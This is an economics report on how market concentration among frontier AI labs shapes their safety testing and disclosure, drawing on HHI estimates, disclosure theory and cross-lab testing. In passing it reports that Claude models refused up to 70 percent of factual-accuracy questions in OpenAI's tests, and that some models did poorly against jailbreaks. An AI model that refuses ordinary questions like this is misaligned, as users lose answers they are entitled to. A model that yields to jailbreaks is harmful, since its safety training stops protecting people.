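# How Market Concentration Affects Frontier AI Labs' Investment in Safety Transparency

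## The question, the terms and the state of the market

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders have few ways to find out how dangerous a lab's newest model is, for example whether it would evade the people supervising it, break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. They depend mostly on what the lab looks for and publishes. Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, may change how much a lab looks for and publishes. The question is whether a few dominant labs would find out and disclose more or less about the risks of their models than labs in a crowded market would.

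There are three common, conflicting answers. Some expect competition to increase disclosure, because a lab with a good safety record wants customers to know about it, and customers grow suspicious of labs that keep quiet. Others expect more disclosure when a few labs dominate, because those labs have the money to test thoroughly and less to fear from competitors reading the results. A third group thinks market structure matters little compared with the law, because labs will publish what statutes and courts require.

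### Safety, testing and publication

In this report, safety transparency means producing and publishing checkable information about a model's risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. It includes testing how safe the model is, which requires staff and computing power and often delays release, and publishing the results. Making the model safer, for instance by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons or by watching for misuse once customers have it, is a separate activity with a separate budget.

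Separating safety work from disclosure matters because market structure can push them in opposite directions. Suppose a lab loses its last close rival. Its profits rise, so it can afford more safety research, but it no longer has much commercial reason to publish the findings. Now suppose a second lab is in a tight race. It might publish many pages of favorable test results for a model that it tested for less time than planned. A count of published pages would rank the second lab higher, even though the first might well have better safeguards.

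Most of what labs publish comes in a few standard forms, all written by the labs themselves. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards (Google calls its version a model card). A safety framework is a policy that sets out which risks the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A risk report gives the lab's overall argument about how much danger its models pose at the time of writing, and can cover models that only the lab's own staff use.

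### How concentrated the market is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000/*n*, so dividing 10,000 by an HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with a 40 percent share adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add 400 in total.

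For market shares, a common source is the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which estimates every year how companies divide their spending on access to language models. Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, gave Anthropic 40 percent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. The sum is short:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

That leaves 12 percent, which Menlo divided among Meta's Llama models, Cohere, Mistral and smaller providers. This share would add 144 to the HHI if one firm held all of it, and almost nothing if many tiny firms did. The HHI was therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, or about 2,800, which is about what a market of three and a half equal firms would have.

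Two months later another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reported that OpenAI took about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). That share alone contributes 3,136 points, more than the total for Menlo's whole market. The executives surveyed expected OpenAI's share to slip to 53 percent during 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* (2026). Those shares give 2,809 + 324 + 324 = 3,457, equivalent to just under three firms of equal size.

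Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, as both firms disclose, and each firm's survey ranked the company it had invested in first. Bias may explain some of the gap between the results, but the surveys also measured different markets. For a16z, Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million and left out AI coding startups. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers, asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, and weighted the answers by scale, with startups' applications included. In coding, Anthropic's strongest segment, Menlo put Anthropic's share at 54 percent and OpenAI's at 21 percent. Treated as a separate market, coding would have an HHI of at least 3,357.

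Other definitions of the market change the answer further. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) looked at the platforms companies use to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Of 162 companies that named a main platform in August 2026, 33 percent chose OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's. The squares of those three shares add up to only 1,786, and Anthropic, the leader in Menlo's market, is well behind both OpenAI and Google. Estimates of the market's size also differ. Gartner (2026), a research company, forecast $23.4 billion of spending on general-purpose generative models in 2026. Menlo Ventures, in *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), put companies' annual spending on deploying AI at $177 billion by September, more than seven times as much, largely because it counted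 applications as well as models.

That newer Menlo study also shows the most concentrated market of any. Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model access had risen to 55 percent and OpenAI's to 31, while Google's had fallen to 9. The squares of these shares sum to 4,067, equivalent to a market of two and a half equal-sized firms. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for the study in September.

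The nearest thing to a neutral source is Ramp, a company that handles business spending and can see what its customers pay for. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as a user if it made any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 44.8 percent of businesses in the index paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

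These numbers are adoption rates, and a business that pays two labs counts twice, so squaring them would not properly measure market concentration. Only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, about half of all the paying customers. Customer counts are also a poor measure of sales, since Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that goes to the two leaders. The payments do confirm that two labs are far ahead of the third, and that the gap between those two is much narrower in customers than in Menlo's spending shares.

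Company accounts also show Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, though the two count revenue differently. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its share-offering documents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of some partner sales (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*). About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, whom Menlo's market shares exclude.

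Only one published series covers a longer period. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that the HHI of the market for language-model services was 4,558 in early 2023, 3,215 in early 2024, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. Over those three years, OpenAI's estimated share fell from 65 to 34 percent, while that of the Chinese lab DeepSeek rose from zero to 13 percent. Du labels the last two HHI values "moderately concentrated" and concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent.

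The label depends on an old threshold. Du counts a market as highly concentrated at 2,500, the threshold that the US antitrust agencies adopted in 2010 and lowered to 1,800 in their December 2023 Merger Guidelines. By the newer standard, every value in the series is highly concentrated, including the latest.

The evidence for the downward trend is also weaker than it looks. Du had no data on transaction volumes and had to estimate shares from proxies. Menlo Ventures' figures have recently shown concentration rising. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a mid-2025 Menlo press release, gave shares of 32, 25, 20, 9 and 1 percent. The squares of those shares sum to 2,131, and the totals since then are 2,770 and 4,067. Some of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek, which has 13 percent of Du's market and 1 percent of Menlo's. Some also comes from whether shares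 are measured by usage or spending. By Menlo's 2026 figures, open-source models accounted for 19 percent of companies' usage but 4 percent of their spending, because they are so cheap.

| Source | What it counts | Leading shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Enterprise use of models | Anthropic 32, OpenAI 25, Google 20 | at least 2,131 |
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | Enterprise spending on model access | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | at least 2,770 |
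| The Decoder, from a16z's survey | Large firms' expected model spending, 2026 | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | at least 3,457 |
| Du, early 2026 | Language-model services, by proxy | OpenAI 34, DeepSeek 13 | 2,086 |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for building agents | OpenAI 33, Google 24, Anthropic 11 | at least 1,786 |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Enterprise spending on model access | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | at least 4,067 |

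It is fairly clear from these figures that concentration is high. Only the agent-platform figure is below 1,800, and one more platform with a 6 percent share would raise it above that threshold. Gartner's *Innovation Guide for Generative AI Model Providers* (2025) also described the market as highly concentrated, and attributed this to the data, computing power and engineers that a model needs. It is much harder to tell whether concentration is rising or falling. Anyone who wants to show that labs disclosed more (or less) as the market concentrated first has to specify which market and which months.

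### Rivals, rivalry and entry

An HHI summarizes market shares, though people often use it as if it measured competition. It helps to distinguish how many rivals a lab has, how close they are, and how easily a new one could appear.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts with 36 major providers of general-purpose models, but three of them collect 95 percent of the spending in Menlo's latest figures. A count of providers also leaves out the ties between firms. A cloud company may rent computers to a lab, own shares in it and train competing models. Cen and colleagues built their dataset partly to trace such links. Two labs that depend on the same supplier or investor may be less independent than they appear.

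Closeness is how readily customers would switch. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, measured it with a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without a fixed test. In November 2024 the top model had a 55.3 percent chance of beating the second-placed one on a given request and a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth, so the four were nearly interchangeable. A year earlier OpenAI's GPT-4 had no close rival, but by November 2024, 16 labs had passed it. Korinek and Vipra thought the price war came close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until price barely covers cost. Despite this fierce rivalry, OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue.

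Something similar holds in late 2026. Kharazian found that the average price of model output fell 21 percent in a month, in a market where two labs receive most of the money. The market leader has also changed. Menlo put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at 50 percent in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12 percent, and within two years Anthropic was ahead.

Potential entry is competition from firms that could join the market but have not yet done so. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. That is a demanding condition, but SpaceXAI, which now sells Grok, added 2.2 percentage points to its share of Ramp's business customers in October 2026 alone. An incumbent that expects a new competitor may guard its research or try to win customers' trust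 long before the newcomer has a measurable market share.

These differences matter a good deal for disclosure. A lab with one rival a month behind it has more reason to worry about publishing a useful technique than a lab with ten rivals two years behind. Some economic models fix the number of labs at two and change only whether they compete or collude. Their results concern rivalry and can't be applied directly to a merger, which reduces the number of labs.

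### Unravelling

The standard argument for expecting firms to disclose without being legally required to starts from buyers' suspicion. In a simple example, sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

If every seller keeps quiet, buyers expect average quality and pay 50. A seller with quality 80 then loses 30 by keeping quiet, so it reveals its quality, and so does every other seller above 50. Buyers can now tell that the silent sellers range from 0 to 50, so they pay those sellers 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to reveal their quality. The price for silent sellers then falls to 12.5, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with every seller but the very worst revealing its quality, because buyers assume that a seller who keeps quiet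 is the worst.

Now let disclosure cost something, say 10. Starting again from a silent market, a seller gains by speaking only if its quality minus 10 exceeds 50, so those above 60 speak. Silence falls to 30, and those above 40 join them. Silence falls to 20, then to 15, then to 12.5, but this time the process stops short of the bottom. Call the stopping point *t*. The silent sellers run from 0 to *t* and buyers pay *t*/2 for them, while a seller exactly at *t* must be indifferent:

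*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Only sellers with quality above 20 disclose. A seller with quality 15 would net 5 by disclosing but gets 10 by staying silent. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 25 the bottom half of the market stays silent, and at a cost of 50 all of it does. This is awkward for AI safety, because the sellers who stop disclosing first as the cost rises are those with the most dangerous products.

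This arithmetic does not depend on the number of sellers. A monopolist with quality 80 faces the same suspicious buyers and has the same reason to disclose it. If concentration affects disclosure, it must do so by changing the conditions the result depends on.

One condition for unraveling is that buyers can believe what sellers tell them. If a seller with a quality score of 15 can claim a 90 without being caught, buyers can't rely on any seller's claims, and unraveling doesn't happen. Customers can check a model's speed or price within minutes, but few could rerun a lab's tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

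Sellers also have to know their own quality, and buyers have to know that they do. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the sellers have never tested their product, so they are silent because they have nothing to reveal. These untested sellers are worth 50 on average, which raises the price buyers will pay any silent seller. Unravelling then stops at a quality of about 41, and tested sellers below that level stay silent because buyers can't distinguish them from untested ones. Worse, a lab that suspects a bad result may prefer not to run the test. Testing and publication therefore need separate treatment, even though safety transparency covers both.

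Buyers must also notice a lab's silence and care about it. Some evidence suggests that they do. In Menlo's 2024 survey, as quoted by Willison (2024), 46 percent of organisations named security and safety as a reason for switching models, slightly more than named price. But that answer combines the risk of leaking the customer's own data with the risk of harm to other people. Such harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and self-interested buyers will not pay much to avoid it. A lab therefore earns little by proving that its model is unusually unlikely to help a terrorist.

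Finally, the burden of disclosure has to be small. In any market, that burden includes staff time and legal exposure. Competition most directly affects the proprietary cost, which is what a lab loses when rivals learn something useful from its publications. This loss grows as those rivals become closer competitors.

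## The case that more competition makes labs disclose more

Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that competition pushes labs to build safer models. If two labs sell models with similar capabilities, a large company choosing between them will compare how safe they are, so the safer model sells better. Frazier suggests that some executives may be slower to adopt Grok than ChatGPT for this reason. A dominant firm faces less of this pressure. Frazier's example is the telegraph. In 1883, ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, where Western Union dominated, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England.

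As Frazier acknowledges, the argument requires buyers who understand the risks, and whether they do is a large part of the question. Competition may well reward safety once buyers can see it, but that doesn't explain why a lab would show them. Frazier relies partly on outside researchers to inform buyers and partly on SB 53, a California law that requires labs to disclose some safety information. Economists have looked for reasons labs would disclose even without a law.

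### Silence next to a rival's report

When buyers don't know whether a product has been tested, they can't assume that a silent seller is hiding bad results, so sellers face less pressure to disclose. Competition may restore some of that pressure. Stivers (2004), in *Unraveling of Information*, modeled a market with several sellers and this kind of uncertainty, and found that adding sellers strengthens the pressure to disclose.

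Part of the effect is due to probability. The process starts only when a seller has a result good enough to publish, and a larger market is more likely to include such a seller. Suppose, as before, that half of all sellers have never tested their product and the rest publish only if their quality is above 41. Each seller then has a 29.3 percent chance of publishing. With *n* sellers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.707ⁿ, which is 50 percent for two sellers, 65 percent for three and 97 percent for ten.

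Sellers also have a reason to publish unflattering results. In Stivers's model, a firm will reveal something that makes it look bad if that makes its competitors look worse. For example, two labs might both have tested whether their models would help a hacker, while customers have never heard of such a test. One lab got a mediocre result and the other a poor one. If the mediocre lab publishes, customers learn about its weakness, but they also learn that the test exists and start to wonder why the other lab has published nothing. Both labs might have preferred that customers never learn of the test, but neither can count on the other to stay silent. Stivers compares these incentives to a prisoner's dilemma and shows that they lead to full disclosure as the number of firms approaches infinity. *Information revelation in competitive markets* reaches a similar result for products that appeal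 to different tastes, finding that full disclosure is the only symmetric equilibrium when there are enough sellers.

That result holds as the number of sellers approaches infinity, whereas two labs take most of the money in this market. A cost of disclosure, which is not small for labs, can also reverse the result. Woo (2024), in *Disclosure of Product Information After Price Competition*, describes a model by Cheong and Kim in which no seller discloses once there are enough of them, however small the cost. With that many sellers, some rival is almost certain to be nearly as good, so proving one's quality brings in too little extra profit to pay for the proof.

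*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) tested how adding a single rival affects disclosure, using 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. A sender drew a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent, and a receiver guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. In the competitive version, two senders faced one receiver, who named a favorite. The computer then picked one sender to earn money, choosing the favorite with 75 percent probability.

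With a rival present, senders revealed a 2 in 41 percent of cases, up from 25 percent, and a 3 in 85 percent, up from 71 percent. They revealed a 1, the lowest number, in 9 percent of cases, barely more than the 7 percent without a rival. Sheth had expected receivers who could compare an open sender with a silent one to become more suspicious of silence, but their guesses about hidden numbers were about as generous as without a rival. Senders apparently disclosed more because they wanted the receiver to pick them. The experiment supports the claim that a rival increases disclosure, but almost all the increase came from middling results, while the worst results, which matter most in AI safety, mostly stayed hidden.

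The receivers' generosity is also a problem for the theory outside the laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) attributes the scarcity of voluntary disclosure to buyers who fail to draw the right conclusion when a seller withholds information. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, gives hospitals as an example. Patients may keep believing that their hospital is above average, so a mediocre hospital loses little by not publicizing its scores. To draw the right conclusion about an AI lab, a customer would have to read its system card, work out which tests a careful lab would have run, and notice which ones are missing. Large companies can pay someone to do that, and Frazier expects insurers and boards to look into a model's risks before signing a contract. But they will probably look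 first for risks to themselves.

Rival labs may also both be better off not disclosing. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that competing firms may withhold proof of quality even when disclosing it is free. Better-informed buyers can respond more sharply to price differences, and the firms then have to undercut each other. A lab that customers think is slightly less careful than its rival might therefore lose money by proving that it is just as careful, since customers would then choose on price. This objection is strongest when there are only two sellers. Each additional seller might gain by disclosing, so it should be harder for all of them to stay silent in a crowded market.

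### Challengers and potential entrants

Customers tend to give an established brand the benefit of the doubt, so good evidence of quality is worth more to a challenger. Dranove and Jin report the conventional wisdom that strong reviews from *Consumer Reports*, an independent tester, were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the United States in the 1970s. A new lab's own assurances would carry less weight than independent reviews, so it would need outside test results that buyers can compare across labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares how eight companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, use outside testers before release.

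The threat of entry could also make an incumbent more open. Orhun, an economist at the Vienna Graduate School of Finance, modeled an incumbent that knows demand and its own costs, while a possible entrant knows neither. Weak demand or low incumbent costs would deter the entrant, so an incumbent with either wants to publish that information. The entrant therefore takes silence as a sign that conditions favor entry, and in the model's only equilibrium the incumbent reveals everything. By analogy, a lab with excellent safeguards would publish them to show newcomers what they would have to match.

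The analogy is weak because safety is a matter of quality rather than demand or cost. Oh and Park (2019), in *Potential competition and quality disclosure*, modeled quality directly and got the opposite answer. Their incumbent chooses high or low quality and decides whether to disclose it, at no cost. A potential entrant then decides whether to pay to enter and, if it does, chooses its own quality. Disclosure makes entry more attractive because it shows the entrant which quality level would be more profitable. When the cost of entry is in a middle range, the incumbent discloses only after the entrant has arrived.

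Entry at the AI frontier is expensive but possible, as xAI showed. That seems to put it in the model's middle range, although the model has no dollar scale to check this against. A leading lab in this position might avoid publishing how well its safeguards work, in case a newcomer sees an opening for a safer product. Evidence on a different kind of disclosure is more favorable to the original argument. *The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality* (Li, 2010) found that companies disclosed more when new competitors might enter, which supports the case for competition, but less when they had more existing rivals, which weakens it.

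### Testing a rival's model

If a lab doesn't disclose its model's faults, a competitor may. Li and Peeters (2013), in *Rivalry information acquisition and disclosure*, studied this possibility after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which some producers added the chemical melamine to infant formula to make it seem richer in protein. The scandal had an estimated 300,000 victims, including six infants who died. Li and Peeters wondered why honest producers had not reported their rivals.

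Their model has an incumbent, whose quality everyone knows, and an entrant, who has no reputation and so can't prove its quality to anyone. The incumbent can pay to test the entrant's product and then publish or suppress the result. Afterward the two firms set prices. Demand for the incumbent's product is

*q* = *v* + *aθ* − *bθ′* − *mp* + *np′*

where *θ* and *p* are the incumbent's quality and price, *θ′* is the quality that the public expects from the entrant, *p′* is the entrant's price and *v* is a base level of demand. The letters *a*, *b*, *m* and *n* measure how strongly customers respond to each. The entrant's demand has the same form with the roles reversed.

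Publishing a bad result about the entrant affects the incumbent in two ways. Some of the entrant's customers switch to the incumbent, but the entrant also cuts its price to keep them. When Li and Peeters work out the equilibrium prices, exposing a bad rival pays only if 2 × *b* × *m* is greater than *a* × *n*, or, rearranged:

*b*/*a* > ½ × *n*/*m*

When the entrant's quality looks worse, it loses customers, and *b*/*a* is the share of them who go to the incumbent instead of leaving the market. The ratio *n*/*m* is the same share for customers the entrant loses by raising its price. In Li and Peeters's numerical examples, *b*/*a* is a quarter, and exposure is profitable if *n*/*m* is one-eighth but not if it is seven-eighths.

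When exposing the entrant's flaws is profitable, the incumbent publishes its test results on the entrant's product if they fall below a cutoff and withholds better ones. If it tests the entrant in three cases out of four, the cutoff is two-thirds of the way up the quality scale, so the public learns about mediocre products as well as terrible ones.

Labs that compete closely on safety as well as price would normally meet the condition. They may not when bad news scares customers away from the whole industry. After the milk scandal, many countries stopped importing any Chinese dairy products, including those from honest producers. Dranove and Jin give a similar explanation for why cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even when some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A lab that shows how a rival's model could help someone build a weapon also reminds customers and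 legislators that its own model might do the same.

The best-known real case is an exercise OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025, in which each lab ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 protected hidden instructions at least as well as its own best models, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that GPT-4.1, an older kind of chat model, was susceptible to misuse.

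The exercise shows that rivals can find and publish each other's faults, and OpenAI credited Anthropic with testing scenarios outside OpenAI's usual tests, such as whistleblowing. But both labs had agreed to the tests, relaxed some safeguards for each other and released the results on the same day. OpenAI cautioned readers against "sweeping claims" and said that GPT-5, which it had since launched, did better in several of the tested areas. Testing an unwilling competitor would be harder, because a lab controls who may use its models. Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine.

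One-sided testing has become easier since then. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to build test environments for other models, and lists an October 2025 test of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic itself. Labs may do more of this testing because the leading models are similar. Bagnoli and Watts (2010) predict in *Knowing versus Telling Private Information about a Rival* that firms reveal what they know about each other more often when their products are alike, though their model covers rivals' costs and customers rather than safety.

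### The race to the top

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are the best-known advocates of the argument that competing labs will copy each other's safety disclosures. When one lab publishes a safety policy that no law requires, customers, job applicants and officials ask the other labs for theirs. Those labs find it easier to write a policy than to keep explaining why they have none. The first lab then has to go further to stand out again. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." It can work even if few people understand the policies, as long as someone notices which labs have not published one.

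Safety frameworks are the usual example of competing labs pushing each other to disclose more. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI described the 2025 joint testing in similar terms, urging labs to "hold each other accountable and raise the bar."

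The order of publication does not prove that the labs were copying each other, since governments were pressing all of them at once. The month Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, show that firms threatened with stricter rules will disclose "voluntarily" to prevent them, mostly just enough to succeed. In many cases this works only if some firms disclose more than others, which tempts each firm to leave the extra disclosure to the rest. Outside testing also has official backing. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU's code of practice requires signatories, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators assess their models.

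Even if imitation explains the pattern, it needs only two labs, and each additional lab is another that might decline to copy. Copying can also lower standards, because some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the lab's commitments depend on what its rivals do.

### Oversight from outside the lab

Critics of concentration also make the political argument that a lab with no serious rival decides alone which risks to look for and what to tell the public, and that few outsiders know enough to contradict it. Frazier warns that a small group of firms can also capture its regulators more easily.

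In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable biological weapons and other disasters, but does not think this justifies leaving the frontier to a handful of companies. Konwinski cites a 2026 policy under which Anthropic could secretly degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected to the secrecy, but Konwinski thinks the deeper fault was the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. The people who run the labs may be thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system." Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

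The episode also shows that critics can change a leading lab's behavior once they know what it is doing. Critics could learn this from another frontier lab, but Konwinski proposes a different source, a research commons with public and philanthropic funding that would give independent scientists the computing power and model access they need to work at the frontier. Those scientists could check the labs' claims regardless of how many labs there were.

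## The case that a few dominant labs would disclose more

The main economic argument for expecting concentration to increase disclosure is that a lab with no close rival gains more from publishing good test results. In a competitive market, good results make customers think better of a lab's model, but rivals respond by cutting their prices, so the lab can charge only a little more than before. A lab with no close rival can raise its price further, which gives it more reason to pay for the tests. A second argument, about safety, is that labs in a race have less time for precautions, including the tests that would give them something to publish.

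### One owner or two competitors

Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, compared two competing firms with a cartel that controls both of their products. The products sit at the two ends of a line one unit long, with customers spread evenly between them. A customer's place on the line reflects taste, such as a preference for one model's style of writing. Everyone prefers higher quality. A customer at distance *x* from a product gets

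*c* + *q* − *x* − *p*

from buying it, where *q* is the quality the customer expects, *p* is the price and *c* is a base value high enough that everyone buys something. Each product's true quality is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Its maker knows the number and can prove it by paying a disclosure cost *d*, but can't lie about it.

In the duopoly, each firm decides for itself whether to disclose and then sets its price. The cartel, which could equally be a merged company that keeps both products on sale, knows the quality of both products and makes all the decisions. Holding the number of products at two matters because a market with more products is more likely to contain a good one, regardless of competition.

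Suppose firms disclose only quality above 0.6. Buyers then expect a quality of 0.3 when a firm discloses nothing, so a firm with quality of exactly 0.6 raises their expectations by 0.3 if it discloses. In the duopoly, that firm can charge 0.10 more and gains 5 percentage points of market share, while its rival cuts its price by 0.10. The cartel can charge 0.225 more for the same product, and the product gains 7.5 points of share. The cartel also raises the price of its other product by 0.075, because the customers who stay with that product are the ones who like it most.

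A duopolist has less reason to disclose than one might expect. It doesn't care about the customers its rival loses, but the rival wins many of them back by cutting its price.

The size of the difference is easiest to see with a disclosure cost of 0.1. The figures that follow are a calculation from the model. A duopolist whose quality *q* is exactly at the cutoff gains

(*q*/12)(5/3 + *q*/2)

by disclosing. This equals 0.1 when *q* is about 0.61, so duopolists disclose about 39 percent of qualities. A cartel that uses a separate cutoff for each product gains

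3*q*/16 + 3*q*²/32

which equals 0.1 when *q* is about 0.44, so it discloses about 56 percent. The cartel in the paper is more flexible, because it can look at the better product before deciding what to reveal about the worse one. It also discloses about 56 percent, and it leaves buyers with no information about either product in 15 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for the duopolists.

Levin and colleagues prove that the cartel discloses more than the duopolists at every cost between zero and 9/32 (about 0.28). The duopolists stop disclosing at a cost of about 0.18, and the cartel stops at 9/32. Levin and colleagues expect the cartel's lower cutoff to survive changes to the model, but think the comparison of total disclosure probably depends on the details. If firms had to choose prices and disclosure at the same time, duopolists might disclose more products than the cartel at some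 low costs.

### Who benefits from the cartel's disclosure

Customers are worse off under the cartel even though it discloses more. In the model, with a base value of 2 and the same disclosure cost, total customer surplus is about 1.25 under duopoly and 0.26 under the cartel. Customers gain from disclosure in both markets, but going from complete silence to complete disclosure would add only about 0.01 to their surplus under the cartel, far less than they lose from its higher prices.

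The paper measures welfare as the firms' profits plus the customers' surplus, so prices cancel out and welfare depends on how well customers are matched to products and how much firms spend on disclosure. Too few customers switch to the better product in either market. This problem is worse under duopoly, but the cartel spends more on disclosure. Welfare is therefore higher under the cartel when disclosure is cheap and higher under duopoly when it is moderately expensive. Duopoly already produces higher welfare at a disclosure cost of 0.1.

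Both markets have too much disclosure by this standard. Each firm discloses to look better than a silent firm, and much of its gain comes at the expense of firms that buyers now think less of. At a cost of 0.1, society would be best off with no disclosure.

That changes if firms must choose a disclosure policy before they learn their quality. Firms in both markets then disclose too little, though the cartel still discloses more than the duopolists. A lab makes this kind of choice when its safety framework promises to publish test results however they turn out. At a cost of 0.1, neither the duopolists nor the cartel would make such a promise, even though both would disclose good results once they had them.

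### Closer competitors

Replacing a cartel with two rivals is only one way to make a market more competitive. Making the rivals' products more alike is another, and Jansen (2015), in *A Note on Quality Disclosure and Competition*, shows that it can have the opposite effect. Jansen keeps the duopoly but multiplies the distance *x* by a number *k*, which measures how much customers mind buying the product that suits them less. A lower *k* means closer substitutes. The cutoff for disclosure becomes

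⅓ × [√((6*k* − 1)² + 216*dk*) − (6*k* − 1)]

Making the products more similar raises the cutoff when *d* is below 1/9, so firms disclose less, and lowers it when *d* is above 1/9, so they disclose more. When *d* is exactly 1/9, the cutoff is two-thirds however similar the products are.

The cartel still discloses more than the duopolists, as in the original result, but it doesn't follow that any increase in competitive pressure reduces disclosure. The effect of similarity is also fairly small. Reducing *k* from 1 to ½ raises the cutoff from 0.33 to 0.36 when the cost is 0.05, and lowers it from 0.86 to 0.83 when the cost is 0.15. For frontier labs, whose products customers often find nearly interchangeable, the model predicts that the closeness of the race matters much less than whether the labs have a common owner.

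### Silence that avoids a price war

In *Competition and Disclosure*, Board (2009) shows when one of two rival firms would stay silent about its quality to avoid a price war, even if disclosure were free. In the model, customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and each firm knows both firms' quality. As Levin and colleagues describe the result, the better firm always discloses, while the worse firm discloses only if its quality is neither too low nor too close to its rival's. If customers knew the two were almost equal, they would choose mainly on price, so the worse firm does better by letting them think its product is worse than it is and selling to those who care less about quality. Board finds that a law requiring disclosure can make customers better off at the firms' expense.

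The second firm in this example could be a lab whose safeguards are nearly as good as the market leader's. It would be withholding good news, even though buyers' suspicion of firms that stay silent is supposed to make that unprofitable.

Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show when that suspicion fails. Their two firms also sit at the ends of a line, but the customers near firm B tend to care about quality, while those near firm A tend not to. Imagine that B sells mostly to hospitals and A mostly to game studios. Suppose that both products are good, that B has proved it, and that customers who care about quality would pay 0.6 more for a good product than for a bad one. If A also proves its quality, both firms charge 1 and earn 0.50. If A stays silent and buyers think its product is as likely to be bad as good, A charges 1.13 and earns 0.54, while B charges 1.23 and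 earns 0.64. (This is a calculation from the model, with a travel cost of 1 and the strongest link between location and concern for quality.)

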